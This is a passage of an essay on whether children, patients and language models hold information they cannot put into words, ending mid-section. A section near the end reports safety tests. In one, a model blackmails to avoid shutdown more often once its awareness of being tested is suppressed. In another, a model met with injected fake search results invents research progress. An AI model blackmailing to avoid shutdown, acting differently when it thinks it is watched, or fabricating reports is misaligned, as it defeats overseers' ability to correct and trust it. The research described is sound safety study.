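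Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have produced the brain activity automatically. Owen's team answered that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas automatic responses to words are brief. So she was probably following the instruction. Imagining tennis on request shows that she understood a command, and perhaps that she could answer questions the same way, but it does not report anything.

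In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues, working with Owen, found that five of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of the five simple yes-or-no questions about his life, including some about his father's name. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking through familiar places for the other. The scans showed the correct answer to five of the six questions and nothing clear for the sixth. Tennis has no natural connection with "yes", so he had to understand the code, remember it and use it to express a fact about his family.

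The largest study so far, which Yelena Bodien and colleagues published in 2024, included 353 patients at six centres. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60, or about 25%, followed commands on a brain scan or in recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. Of the 112 who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43, or 38%, did so on these tests. The tests therefore missed 69 people who evidently could understand and respond, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

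### Testing a criterion

These cases suggest that a response without words counts as a report if the person means it as an answer, could give the same answer in another way if asked, and could withhold it.

The first condition separates a child who points to an exit from a child who glances at it. The second excludes information tied to one movement. D.F., for example, could use information about the slot to post a card through it but not to match its angle. The third excludes blushing and wincing, from which other people can learn a great deal whether or not the person wants them to.

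Blindsight shows that the first condition needs to be more precise. D.B. meant his guess as an answer, could have given it by voice or by pointing, and could have refused to guess. But he was not telling anyone what he saw. He could answer "Which would you choose if you had to?" but not "What is there?" A report without words, like a verbal report, should convey what the person perceives, knows or did.

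The second condition is too strict if the other way of answering has to be speech, or even movement, since Monti's patient could neither speak nor move. A person only needs to be able to adopt a new code, and he did that when the researchers gave him one. A split-brain patient's left hand may also be able to draw the object it has just picked out, so its answer is not tied to a single movement. The hand's response may meet all three conditions even though the patient says he saw nothing. We can use the criterion to tell that a report has been made without learning whether it belongs to the same subject as the spoken denial.

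The third condition excludes some responses that are clearly reports. James Russell and colleagues played a game with three-year-olds in which the children won a sweet by pointing an opponent to an empty box. Many kept pointing to the box with the sweet in it, even though they lost each time. They were surely telling the opponent where the sweet was, even if they could not stop themselves. Being able to withhold a response is therefore good evidence that the response is a report, but not a requirement.

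The person must also be able to withhold the response's message, not just the movement. Adults can look away from anything they choose, but most of the time they don't control their gaze because of what it will reveal. Sometimes they do, and so do infants. In the experiment with 20-month-olds that Dehaene cites, by Louise Goupil and colleagues, the infants had to point to where a toy was hidden. Those who had learned that they could ask a parent for help by looking at them did so more often when they had no way of knowing where the toy was. A glance at a parent can therefore be a request, unlike a glance at the place where a mouse will appear, even though the two may look alike on film.

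A single movement can also be a report in one respect and not in another. Bridgeman and Huemer showed people two targets inside the misleading frame and told them which one to jab. People still hit the correct target accurately. Their choice of target showed which one they took the instruction to mean, and they could have named it instead. But they were not asserting anything about its exact position, although their fingers landed on it.

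### Signing, pointing and spontaneous gesture

| | Does the person mean it as an answer? | Can they switch to another way of giving it? | Can they withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an explanation | Yes | Yes, for example by writing it | Yes |
| Pointing in answer to "where?" | Yes | Yes, for example by nodding when someone else points there | Usually |
| Spontaneous gesture during an explanation | Unclear; the speaker may intend only the words as the answer | Researchers have not asked for the same idea in another form straight afterwards | Speakers can keep their hands still, but may not be able to hide the idea while gesturing |

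Even a signer's hands can report one thing and reveal another, as when a deaf child signs one procedure and gestures a different one.

What deliberate pointing means often depends on the question. A child who points to a box after someone asks "Where is the cheese?" has made a statement, but without the question, the same movement might mean "look at that" or "give me that". Likewise, a girl who points to a fourth number could be contradicting her words or only showing which problem she means. Which of these she is doing may depend on what she thinks she was asked.

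Perner and Dienes disagree with Garber and colleagues about whether children's gestures during maths problems meet the first condition, which requires that the children mean to communicate something. Neither side tested this, but the other two conditions could be used to test it.

To test whether a child can express in another form what she has shown by pointing, an experimenter could give her a fresh copy of the problem straight after her explanation and ask her to keep her hands off the board. The experimenter would then touch each number she might have used, and she would say "yes" or "no". If she said "yes" to the fourth number, which she had pointed to but not mentioned, she could express the idea without the gesture. If she said "no", the idea might be tied to the gesture, or her finger might only have been following her eyes. A control group would be necessary because some children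 might say "yes" to every number.

To test whether the girl can withhold the idea, the experimenter could turn her explanation into a guessing game. She would explain a problem to a partner who tried to guess every method she had thought of, and she would win a sticker for each one the partner missed. The partner would watch a silent film of her, so that only her gestures could reveal her methods. If she knew what her gestures conveyed, she should stop pointing at the fourth number, though she might still point at the others. Nine-year-olds are much better at this kind of deception than three-year-olds, so if she kept pointing at all four, poor self-control would be a less likely explanation than it was for the children who kept losing their sweets.

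## Can something be conscious and still impossible to say?

A girl who stopped pointing at the fourth number in order to win a sticker would have to know what her pointing revealed, but she might still be unable to explain the method in words. If people can be fully aware of something and still fail to say it, then a child who gestures an idea without ever stating it may be aware of that idea, and her silence cannot show otherwise. As examples of such awareness, philosophers and psychologists usually cite skills, shades of colour, letters seen in a flash, and the thoughts of people who have lost their language. Some of these examples are less convincing than others because it is not clear that the person is aware of what goes unsaid.

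### More than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi is famous for claiming that "we can know more than we can tell". Exactly what this means is hard to say, as he admitted and as *tacit knowledge* (2020) also notes. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

Polanyi distinguishes what people attend to from what they rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat in his hands. If he looks at the bat, he misses. Polanyi thinks people can say what they are attending to but often cannot say what they are relying on, and he calls their knowledge of the latter tacit.

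He denies that tacit knowledge is always unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling her body, though she cannot state the principles by which she keeps her balance. By contrast, in an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to stop an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and they could not say how they did it.

The skier is a weaker example than she seems. She was aware that her weight was on her left leg, and she could probably say so. She cannot state the principles of balance, but she may not be aware of them either.

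Polanyi's example of faces is better. A description of a friend's face will usually fit millions of other people, yet most of us could pick the friend out at a glance. He says the British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, chins and other features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, and that even this was only one clue among others. A witness may not know which features she relies on, but she is certainly aware of how the face looks, and she cannot describe it well enough for someone else to find the man.

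### Showing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained the cyclist's silence differently, arguing that knowing how to do something is not knowledge of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his main argument. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person first had to consider some fact about how to do it. Considering a fact is also something people do well or badly, so to do it intelligently she would first have to consider another fact, and so on without end. Since she would then never act, Ryle concluded that knowing how is an ability. If he is right, the cyclist is not leaving out any fact she knows about balance.

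Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that people can use their knowledge of a fact without stopping to consider it, so the regress never starts. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door just turns it. They proposed that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that *this is a way for me to ride a bicycle*. She may be unable to describe that way in words, but she can get on and say "like this".

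But Hannah could know such a fact and still fall off. Suppose a friend points to a passing cyclist and truthfully tells her, "That is a way for you to ride." Hannah now knows that this way would work for her, but she has not learned to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that she must think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do and not just something to watch. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu 2025) names the philosopher Stephen Schiffer as the most notable critic of this addition. The phrase does seem to label what the cyclist has and the onlooker lacks without explaining it.

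Polanyi had noticed a similar gap in teaching. When a teacher defines something by pointing at examples, the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. If she succeeds, Polanyi says, she has discovered something the teacher could not tell her.

Stanley and Williamson's account suggests when a gesture is part of a statement. If a man says "the fish was this long" and holds his hands apart, "this" refers to the length he shows, so that length is part of what he asserts. Anyone who only hears him misses it. The nine-year-old's words, "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5", make a complete claim without her pointing, so the fourth number is not part of that claim. But if she had said "I added these" while pointing at four numbers, she would have stated that she added all four, and a coder who heard her without seeing the picture would not know what she had said.

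So a person can use words like "this" or "like this", along with a demonstration, to state something that the words alone do not express. A lack of descriptive words is therefore weaker evidence for a lack of awareness, but only in people who use such phrases. In the dispute about knowing how, Ryle and his critics can agree that the cyclist cannot describe what she does, and neither side's theory settles how much of it she is aware of.

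### More shades than names

Colours are a clearer case. A woman who sees two very similar greens side by side can say at once that they differ. If she sees one of them alone an hour later, she will probably not know which it was. In 1951 Rita Halsey and Alphonse Chapanis found that people could reliably identify only about a dozen hues of light when they saw each one alone. People can tell apart roughly 150 hues when they compare them directly.

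She can compare two greens just by seeing both, but to name one she has to match it against a standard she remembers, and memory for colour is much coarser than sight. The philosopher Diana Raffman used this difference to argue that some experiences are ineffable, because people cannot learn words for the finest differences they see if they cannot remember which word goes with which shade.

Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, gives a more general reason. Each experience is highly specific, such as a particular chair seen from a particular angle, whereas the concept of a chair is useful because it ignores these details. He also describes people with damage to the front of the temporal lobes who see a famous face clearly but cannot name the person because they do not recognise whose face it is.

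The philosopher John McDowell pointed out that a person looking at a shade can pick it out exactly by saying "that shade". Like the statement about the fish, this one is completed by a demonstration. It works while the sample is in front of her, but it will not help her tell someone about the colour the next day.

This evidence shows, about as firmly as anything in this area, that people are aware of differences they cannot name. They say that the two greens look different, so no one has to infer the awareness from behaviour, but they see the shades in more detail than they can report. The evidence does not show that a shade is strictly beyond words, because a paint manufacturer can give every one a number.

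### Twelve symbols in a twentieth of a second

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) investigated why people who glimpse a card covered in letters can name only a few, but insist that they "have seen more than they can remember afterwards". He showed five observers cards for a twentieth of a second. On the largest cards, which had 12 letters and numbers in three rows of four, they wrote down an average of 4.3 correctly. With six-letter cards, they did no better when he left the letters visible for half a second, so the shortness of the flash did not cause the limit.

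Sperling then asked for only one row. Just after the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signalled whether the observers should write the top, middle or bottom row. They got about three of the four symbols right. Since they could not know in advance which row he would ask for, they must have had about three symbols available from each row, or 9.1 of the 12 in all. When he delayed the tone by a second, they got only 38% of the row right, which implies that about 4.6 symbols were available, hardly more than they reported when asked for all the rows.

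Block (2011), in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, uses experiments like this to argue that people are conscious of more than they can report or think about. The observers say they saw all the symbols, and the row-by-row results show that they briefly had detailed information about most of them. But only about four fit in working memory, which people use for thinking and reporting. Block concludes that the observers experienced the detail of the others without having cognitive access to it.

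Block's critics accept Sperling's numbers but dispute what the observers experienced. They suggest the observers might have been conscious of 12 letter-like shapes but of the exact form of only a few. Block objects that this requires a peculiar "generic" kind of conscious perception, of a letter with no particular shape. But the critics' view has some experimental support. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues put false letters, such as reversed ones, into arrays like Sperling's, and people often believed they had seen only real letters. If they had been experiencing every shape in detail, they should have noticed more of the false ones.

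Ian Phillips has suggested that the tone may affect the experience itself, because it comes so soon after the flash that the brain may not yet have settled what the person sees. Claire Sergent and colleagues later found that people were more likely to report seeing a faint pattern if their attention was drawn to its location just after it disappeared. Workspace theorists instead propose that the extra information is preconscious until the tone directs attention to it. *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* questions the assumption that visual information passes through a series of stores, each smaller than the last.

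A more philosophical objection appears in *Cognitive Access* (2011). If there is something it is like *for the observer* to see the letters she does not report, she must in some sense have access to her experience. Block has said that this access need not be cognitive, but the objection is that nobody has explained what else it could be.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people can have information they do not report, but only disputed evidence that they are conscious of it. *From structure to experience* describes the separation of experience from access as contested.

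Even if Block is right, these letters are not impossible to say. The philosopher Josh Myers points out that Block claims people have not accessed some of what they experience, not that they could not. An observer could have named almost any one letter, though not all of them, if the right tone had sounded in time. Most of the letters were therefore available for a fraction of a second, in the sense of "available" that matters for the pointing child. The child had much longer, and six explanations in which to mention one more number, so this kind of bottleneck is unlikely to explain her silence.

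### What gets lost on the way to words

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat the problem as one of measurement. On their account, the richness of an experience is the amount of information in it, and its ineffability is the amount that is lost when someone expresses it. If *S* is the experience and *M* the message, then

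ineffability = *H*(*S* | *M*) = *H*(*S*) − *I*(*S*; *M*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify the experience, and *I*(*S*; *M*) is the number that the message supplies. Suppose a woman sees one of eight equally likely shades, four of them reds and four blues. Specifying the shade takes three answers, or three bits. If she says "red", she supplies one bit and two are lost. If she says "dark red", and two of the four reds are dark, only one is lost. Ineffability in this sense comes in degrees and depends on both the experience and her description of it.

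Ji and colleagues propose that the loss begins in working memory, where brain activity drifts towards one of a limited number of stable patterns called attractors. Similarly, a marble rolling over a surface with several hollows can take countless paths but always ends up in a hollow. What a person says depends on the attractor. If her experience depends on the whole path, two different experiences can lead to the same attractor and produce the same words. More information is then lost because words are discrete symbols and experiences vary in many ways at once.

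There is evidence that brains use such patterns. In a study of the mouse auditory cortex that Ji and colleagues cite, small groups of cells had one, two or three distinct responses and switched abruptly between them. A computer using only these responses could identify the sound the mouse had heard with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% when it used the full activity. So this part of the brain does sort its activity into a few types, but in this case the sorting lost very little of the information needed to identify the sound.

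The model is a way of reasoning about ineffability, not an experiment that detects it. It is also compatible with both sides of the dispute over Sperling's letters. Experience might depend on the marble's whole path or only on where it stops. In the second case, nothing conscious is lost until the person starts to speak. The mathematics would also apply to information that was never conscious, such as the detail in a photograph that a one-line caption leaves out.

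*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) has the same difficulty when it compares the tens of megabits per second that flow through the optic nerve with the few hundred bits, at most, that people can consciously report. Much of what the eye sends to the brain never becomes conscious, so the gap between experience and speech must be smaller than these figures suggest. The information-loss account explains why reports would be incomplete if experience is rich, but it gives no independent evidence that the missing part was experienced.

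### People who have lost their language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. It can affect speech, comprehension or both. If awareness depended on being able to put things into words, people with severe aphasia should be aware of very little.

Some people with severe aphasia can still make sense of events or do arithmetic. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the left side of the brain, including the areas that normally process language. Neither could name any of the pictures aloud, and in writing S.A. named 24 out of 60 and P.R. named 2. Both could still judge whether the events in pictures were plausible. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who struggled with sentences whose meaning depended on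 word order, but could do calculations with brackets, as well as subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered.

Other studies show that losing language often makes reasoning worse. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, gave stroke patients a card-sorting test. The patients had to work out the sorting rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect", then notice when the rule changed. The 46 patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six sorts, compared with 4.4 for the 35 patients without it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the brain injury.

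Comprehension mattered more than speech, since only the patients whose understanding of language was badly impaired did significantly worse than those without aphasia. On a test of arranging pictures into a story, people with aphasia again did worse on average, but only five of 37 scored in the significantly impaired range. Baldo and colleagues suggest that inner speech helps people reason. Their results are compatible with the case studies, because language could help with reasoning without being necessary for it.

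Reasoning well is still indirect evidence of awareness, but people with aphasia can sometimes provide more direct evidence. In a study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82% of a group whose main difficulty was producing words said they could hear the words they wanted in their heads but could not say them. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost her inner speech in a stroke and, after she recovered, recalled silence in her head and thinking in pictures. Her account depends on memory, but it is hard to see how she could have remembered the silence if she had not been conscious at the time.

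Gesture can partly replace speech. Katharina Hogrefe and colleagues asked 24 people with severe aphasia to retell short films, then showed silent recordings of them to raters, who tried to identify which film each person was describing. Some patients conveyed the story much better than others. Those who also had apraxia, a difficulty with skilled movements, were at a disadvantage, so failing to communicate by gesture, like failing to speak, does not prove that a person lacks the knowledge.

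Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until doctors fitted her with hearing aids at 32. Until then she did chores, looked after younger siblings, and showed her family what she needed by pointing, gesturing and miming. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that only required completing the pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how the parts were related. Her reasoning seems to have suffered from the lack of language, but she was plainly aware of what she wanted, since she could mime it.

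Aphasia is therefore the strongest evidence that people can be aware of something they cannot say. The patients' difficulty is with language, and several independent signs, including their own testimony, show that they know what they mean. This evidence does not extend easily to the child at the blackboard. She speaks fluently, knows all the words in "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5 plus 5", and says most of them while she points. Her silence about the last 5 does not prove that she is unaware of it, but the most obvious alternative explanation, a general loss of words, does not apply to her.

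## Do language models hold information that they cannot report?

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People can question it in ordinary language, so if it holds information that is missing from its answers, a poor vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also do experiments on a model that no one could do on a child. They can record all of its internal activity, change part of it, and ask the same question again.

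These experiments test whether information is available to a model for reasoning and report. Most of the researchers who ran them take no position on the separate question of whether a model experiences anything.

### A sum done one way and explained another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Two sets of internal steps run in parallel. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other produces the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they give 95.

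When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but developed a different way of doing sums during training. Like the split-brain patient P.S. explaining his choice of a shovel, it gave a plausible but wrong explanation.

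Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the addition study to visual illusions that affect what people report but not always how they move. (The evidence for that difference is itself disputed, as the studies of grip size showed.)

The study shows that the model gave a false explanation, but not that it held a true one it could not express. Perner and Dienes's calculator follows its rule without representing it. A model could likewise combine an estimate with a last digit without representing anywhere that it does so, in which case it would have no hidden information about its method to report.

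### Facts that a probe can read

Hidden knowledge of facts is easier to test for, because researchers know the right answers. In *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of three openly available models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They asked questions such as which company makes a certain product, without letting the models look anything up. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them right or wrong.

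The researchers then ranked the answers in two ways. The external ranking used only the model's outputs, such as how likely it was to give each answer, or to call it true when asked. The internal ranking used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. This probe learned from other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The researchers scored each ranking by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the proportion of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. For example, two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so if the right answer ranks higher in five of them, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. On average, the probe's scores were 40% higher than the external ones, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Sometimes the probe ranked the right answer above every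 wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list.

The probe did better even than external measures that had the model judge answers, much as the children did in the rating experiment. The gap is therefore more than the usual difference between recalling an answer and recognising one.

One objection is that a probe may work out the answer itself. A powerful classifier that received the digits of two numbers could learn to add them, and its success would not show that the model had added anything. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those too, it could have learned the real task without much help from the model. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk by using a very simple probe and testing it on new questions. The probe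 might still have picked up something that tends to accompany correct answers, such as how familiar a name is.

A probe can also read information that the model never uses. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing information that probes had found and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. Changing a pattern of activity and seeing the answer change in the expected way is much better evidence of use than a successful probe. Gekhman and colleagues read the models' activity but did not change it, so their study is evidence that the models encoded the facts, not that they could use them.

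A probe's reading comes from a classifier that someone else has built, and the model does nothing to produce it. This makes it different from the gesture of the child at the blackboard, who moves her own finger. A brain scan is a closer comparison, though Monti's patient did contribute to his scans by imagining playing tennis in order to answer.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, then asked what else the model uses them for. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

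A model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for everything in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next. To find out what a middle layer is leading towards, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change there would alter the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. The mathematical name for a table of such effects is a Jacobian, and they call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed

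*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activity in layer ℓ at position *t*, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying the activity in a layer by *J*(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual final calculation gives a ranked list of the words that this activity generally makes more likely.

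In a question about spiders, a pattern for "spider" might make the model more likely to write "eight". Averaging across a thousand unrelated passages mostly cancels out effects like this and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model write "spider". Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe the patterns as "poised" to be verbalised, much as Block describes access-conscious states as poised for use. They call the set of combinations of up to about 25 of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

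### Five tests

Gurnee and colleagues then tested for five properties that workspace theorists associate with conscious access.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then replace the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" before it answers | It names rugby. Across 14 categories, the replacement was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
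| Control on request | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the list in several layers, though the model writes only the sentence |
| Internal reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replace "spider" with "ant" | It answers 6, not 8. Swaps of this kind worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions |
| Flexible use | Replace "France" with "China" in prompts about its capital, language and continent | All three answers change to fit China. In a wider test, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
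| Selectivity | Replace "Spanish" with "French" after it reads a Spanish passage | It says the passage is in French, but continues it in Spanish |

The method partly guaranteed the first result, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model writes. To find out whether these patterns have a special role in reporting, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity when it was asked about a concept, then separated the part inside the J-space from the rest. The J-space part made up 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it put the new concept among the most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. Even that 5% effect disappeared when they stopped the new concept from entering the J-space.

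They did the same for the unspoken steps in two-step questions. Replacing the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside it. When they kept the concept out of the J-space, replacing the outside part worked in only 6% of trials. So this kind of reasoning also relied mostly on the patterns selected for report.

The fifth property bears most directly on unsaid knowledge. To write text in lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has used. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers did appear in the readings. The same swap then changed its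 answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

Breaking a line at the right place resembles gesture more closely than a probe's reading does, because the model produces the line break. The information guided what the model did, and the model could report it if the task required. In a related test, the word "past" appeared in the readings only if the researchers asked when the events of a passage took place, though the model continued the passage in the past tense either way. But the model was given the question before the passage, whereas the children were asked how they had solved a problem only after they had solved it.

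### Unsaid thoughts and suspicious tests

Some information in the J-space seemed ready for report but was missing from the model's answers. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". ("Prompt injection" means hiding instructions or false information in text that a model will read.) Its reply ignored the results and described invented research progress instead. The readings suggest that the model registered something odd that it could have reported but didn't.

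In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This suggests that the information had affected its behaviour as well as its comments.

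Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation for part of this effect in one of the three invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The intervention might just stop the model from writing words like "test". Since a model reads back what it has written, leaving out those words could change what it does next. Nanda still thinks there is probably some direct effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it did not mention a test.

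### What still works

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model could do without the J-space by removing the ten most active patterns at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was already likely to write next, so that the removal would not simply prevent it from answering.

The model still wrote fluently. It could judge whether a sentence was grammatical or a review was positive, find answers in a passage, and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the treatment. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets all became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact.

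Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The results were more mixed. The model did well on multiple-choice questions but scored well below the smaller model when it had to produce its own answers to trivia questions. This looks like another difference between recognition and recall, and it makes "automatic" a less precise description of what survived.

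Maths problems were an exception. The model did much better on them when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it could then store the intermediate steps in its written output. If so, a model can reason with a result it cannot access internally by reading what it has written. People can do this too. Zazetsky, for example, learned about his own past from his automatic writing.

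### Information without a word

The lens finds only patterns that correspond to items in the model's vocabulary. If a model could reason with something that had no word, the lens would miss it or show only fragments of it. The lens therefore cannot show that a model can put everything available to it into words.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens misses some information. It can show "prompt" and "injection", but not "prompt injection" as one idea. It also does not show how ideas fit together, so a reading of "dog", "man" and "bite" would not reveal who bit whom. They also found that some patterns identified by another method affected later processing even more widely than the lens's patterns, which they take as evidence that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

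Nanda and two of his students came across an example in Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available Chinese model. Its vocabulary has single items for the Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence". These appeared in the lens readings when the model reached an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that might be poetry or prose, often shortly before "poem" or "song". Early evidence suggests that they help the model identify the kind of text. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar patterns that the lens can't show. But "what does this mean" is easy to say in English, and the lens can't show it only because it takes four words, so it is not an example of something that words can't express.

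In a stronger test, researchers would search for patterns that many later parts of a model use, whether or not those patterns make any particular word more likely. They would intervene on the patterns to check that the model reasons with them, then ask the model about them in several ways. A pattern that the model used flexibly but never managed to describe would be a candidate for information that is available to it but that it cannot put into words.

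Such patterns may be rare in models that produce only text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's workspace may be verbal because it can act only through words, while people also act with their bodies, so their workspace may be less verbal. They predict that the workspace of models that can generate images could develop a visual part. If they are right, text-only models are unlikely to have anything like Karmiloff-Smith's secondary explicit level, where a child is conscious of an idea that has no verbal form.

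### Is it really a workspace?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the method largely guarantees its own conclusion. He says the lens measures readiness for report, and that reasoning and flexible use naturally go along with it. If being conscious just means being ready for report, he argues, then no report could count against the theory, so it is unfalsifiable. He adds that much of the same structure appears with the logit lens, an older and more direct measure that applies the model's final calculation to a middle layer.

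Hoel's argument is a good objection to using the lens as a detector of consciousness. It is weaker against the finding that the same patterns serve both report and reasoning, because that finding could have turned out to be false. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings while the model was continuing the Spanish passage, but replacing it did not change the continuation. The pattern for "spider" could likewise have had no effect on the model's answer about the number of legs. The objection is also weaker against claims about availability than against claims about experience.

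In their invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. One set of patterns might be available because it helps with arithmetic and another because it helps with fiction, with little connection between the two. The lens selects patterns that have large effects, so the unusual influence of J-space patterns on the rest of the model could partly reflect how the researchers chose them. Butlin and colleagues see some signs of a more unified system, such as components that preferentially copy J-space patterns from one position in the text to another. They do not find this evidence conclusive.

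It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Hoel points to an outside analysis of open models that found no sharp division. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that showing only a sample of layers makes them look sharper. They also say they have no principled way to tell where the workspace ends and preparation for the next word begins.

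Nanda's team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen. They found a weak effect on the model's reports, moderate control on request, and clear results when the model worked between languages. Their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of their own errors or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, replacing the final answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate step, so Qwen may not have been taking two steps. Its pattern for Paris might be roughly its pattern for France plus a general pattern for capitals, in which case replacing the France pattern would also affect the Paris one. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer, which is hard to explain by overlapping patterns. Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory but has no strong opinion on whether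 to call it a global workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". But their first draft noted that the study had not shown the abrupt, all-or-none ignition they expect in brains. The Anthropic team then gave the model artificial blends of two country names. In the early layers, its activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. The team could measure this without the lens, so the result also partly answers the charge of circularity, though Hoel thinks it shows only that a model eventually settles on an interpretation.

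The commentary also led to an experiment resembling the exclusion tests used with people. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. The model needed the information to hold back an answer, and the pointing child has not yet provided evidence of this kind.

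Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences from human consciousness. A model has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations, and its activity passes through the layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain. They think questions about experience will stop seeming mysterious once the processing is well understood. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether models have experiences, partly because experience might depend on a living body or something else workspace theory leaves out.

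### What models report about their own states

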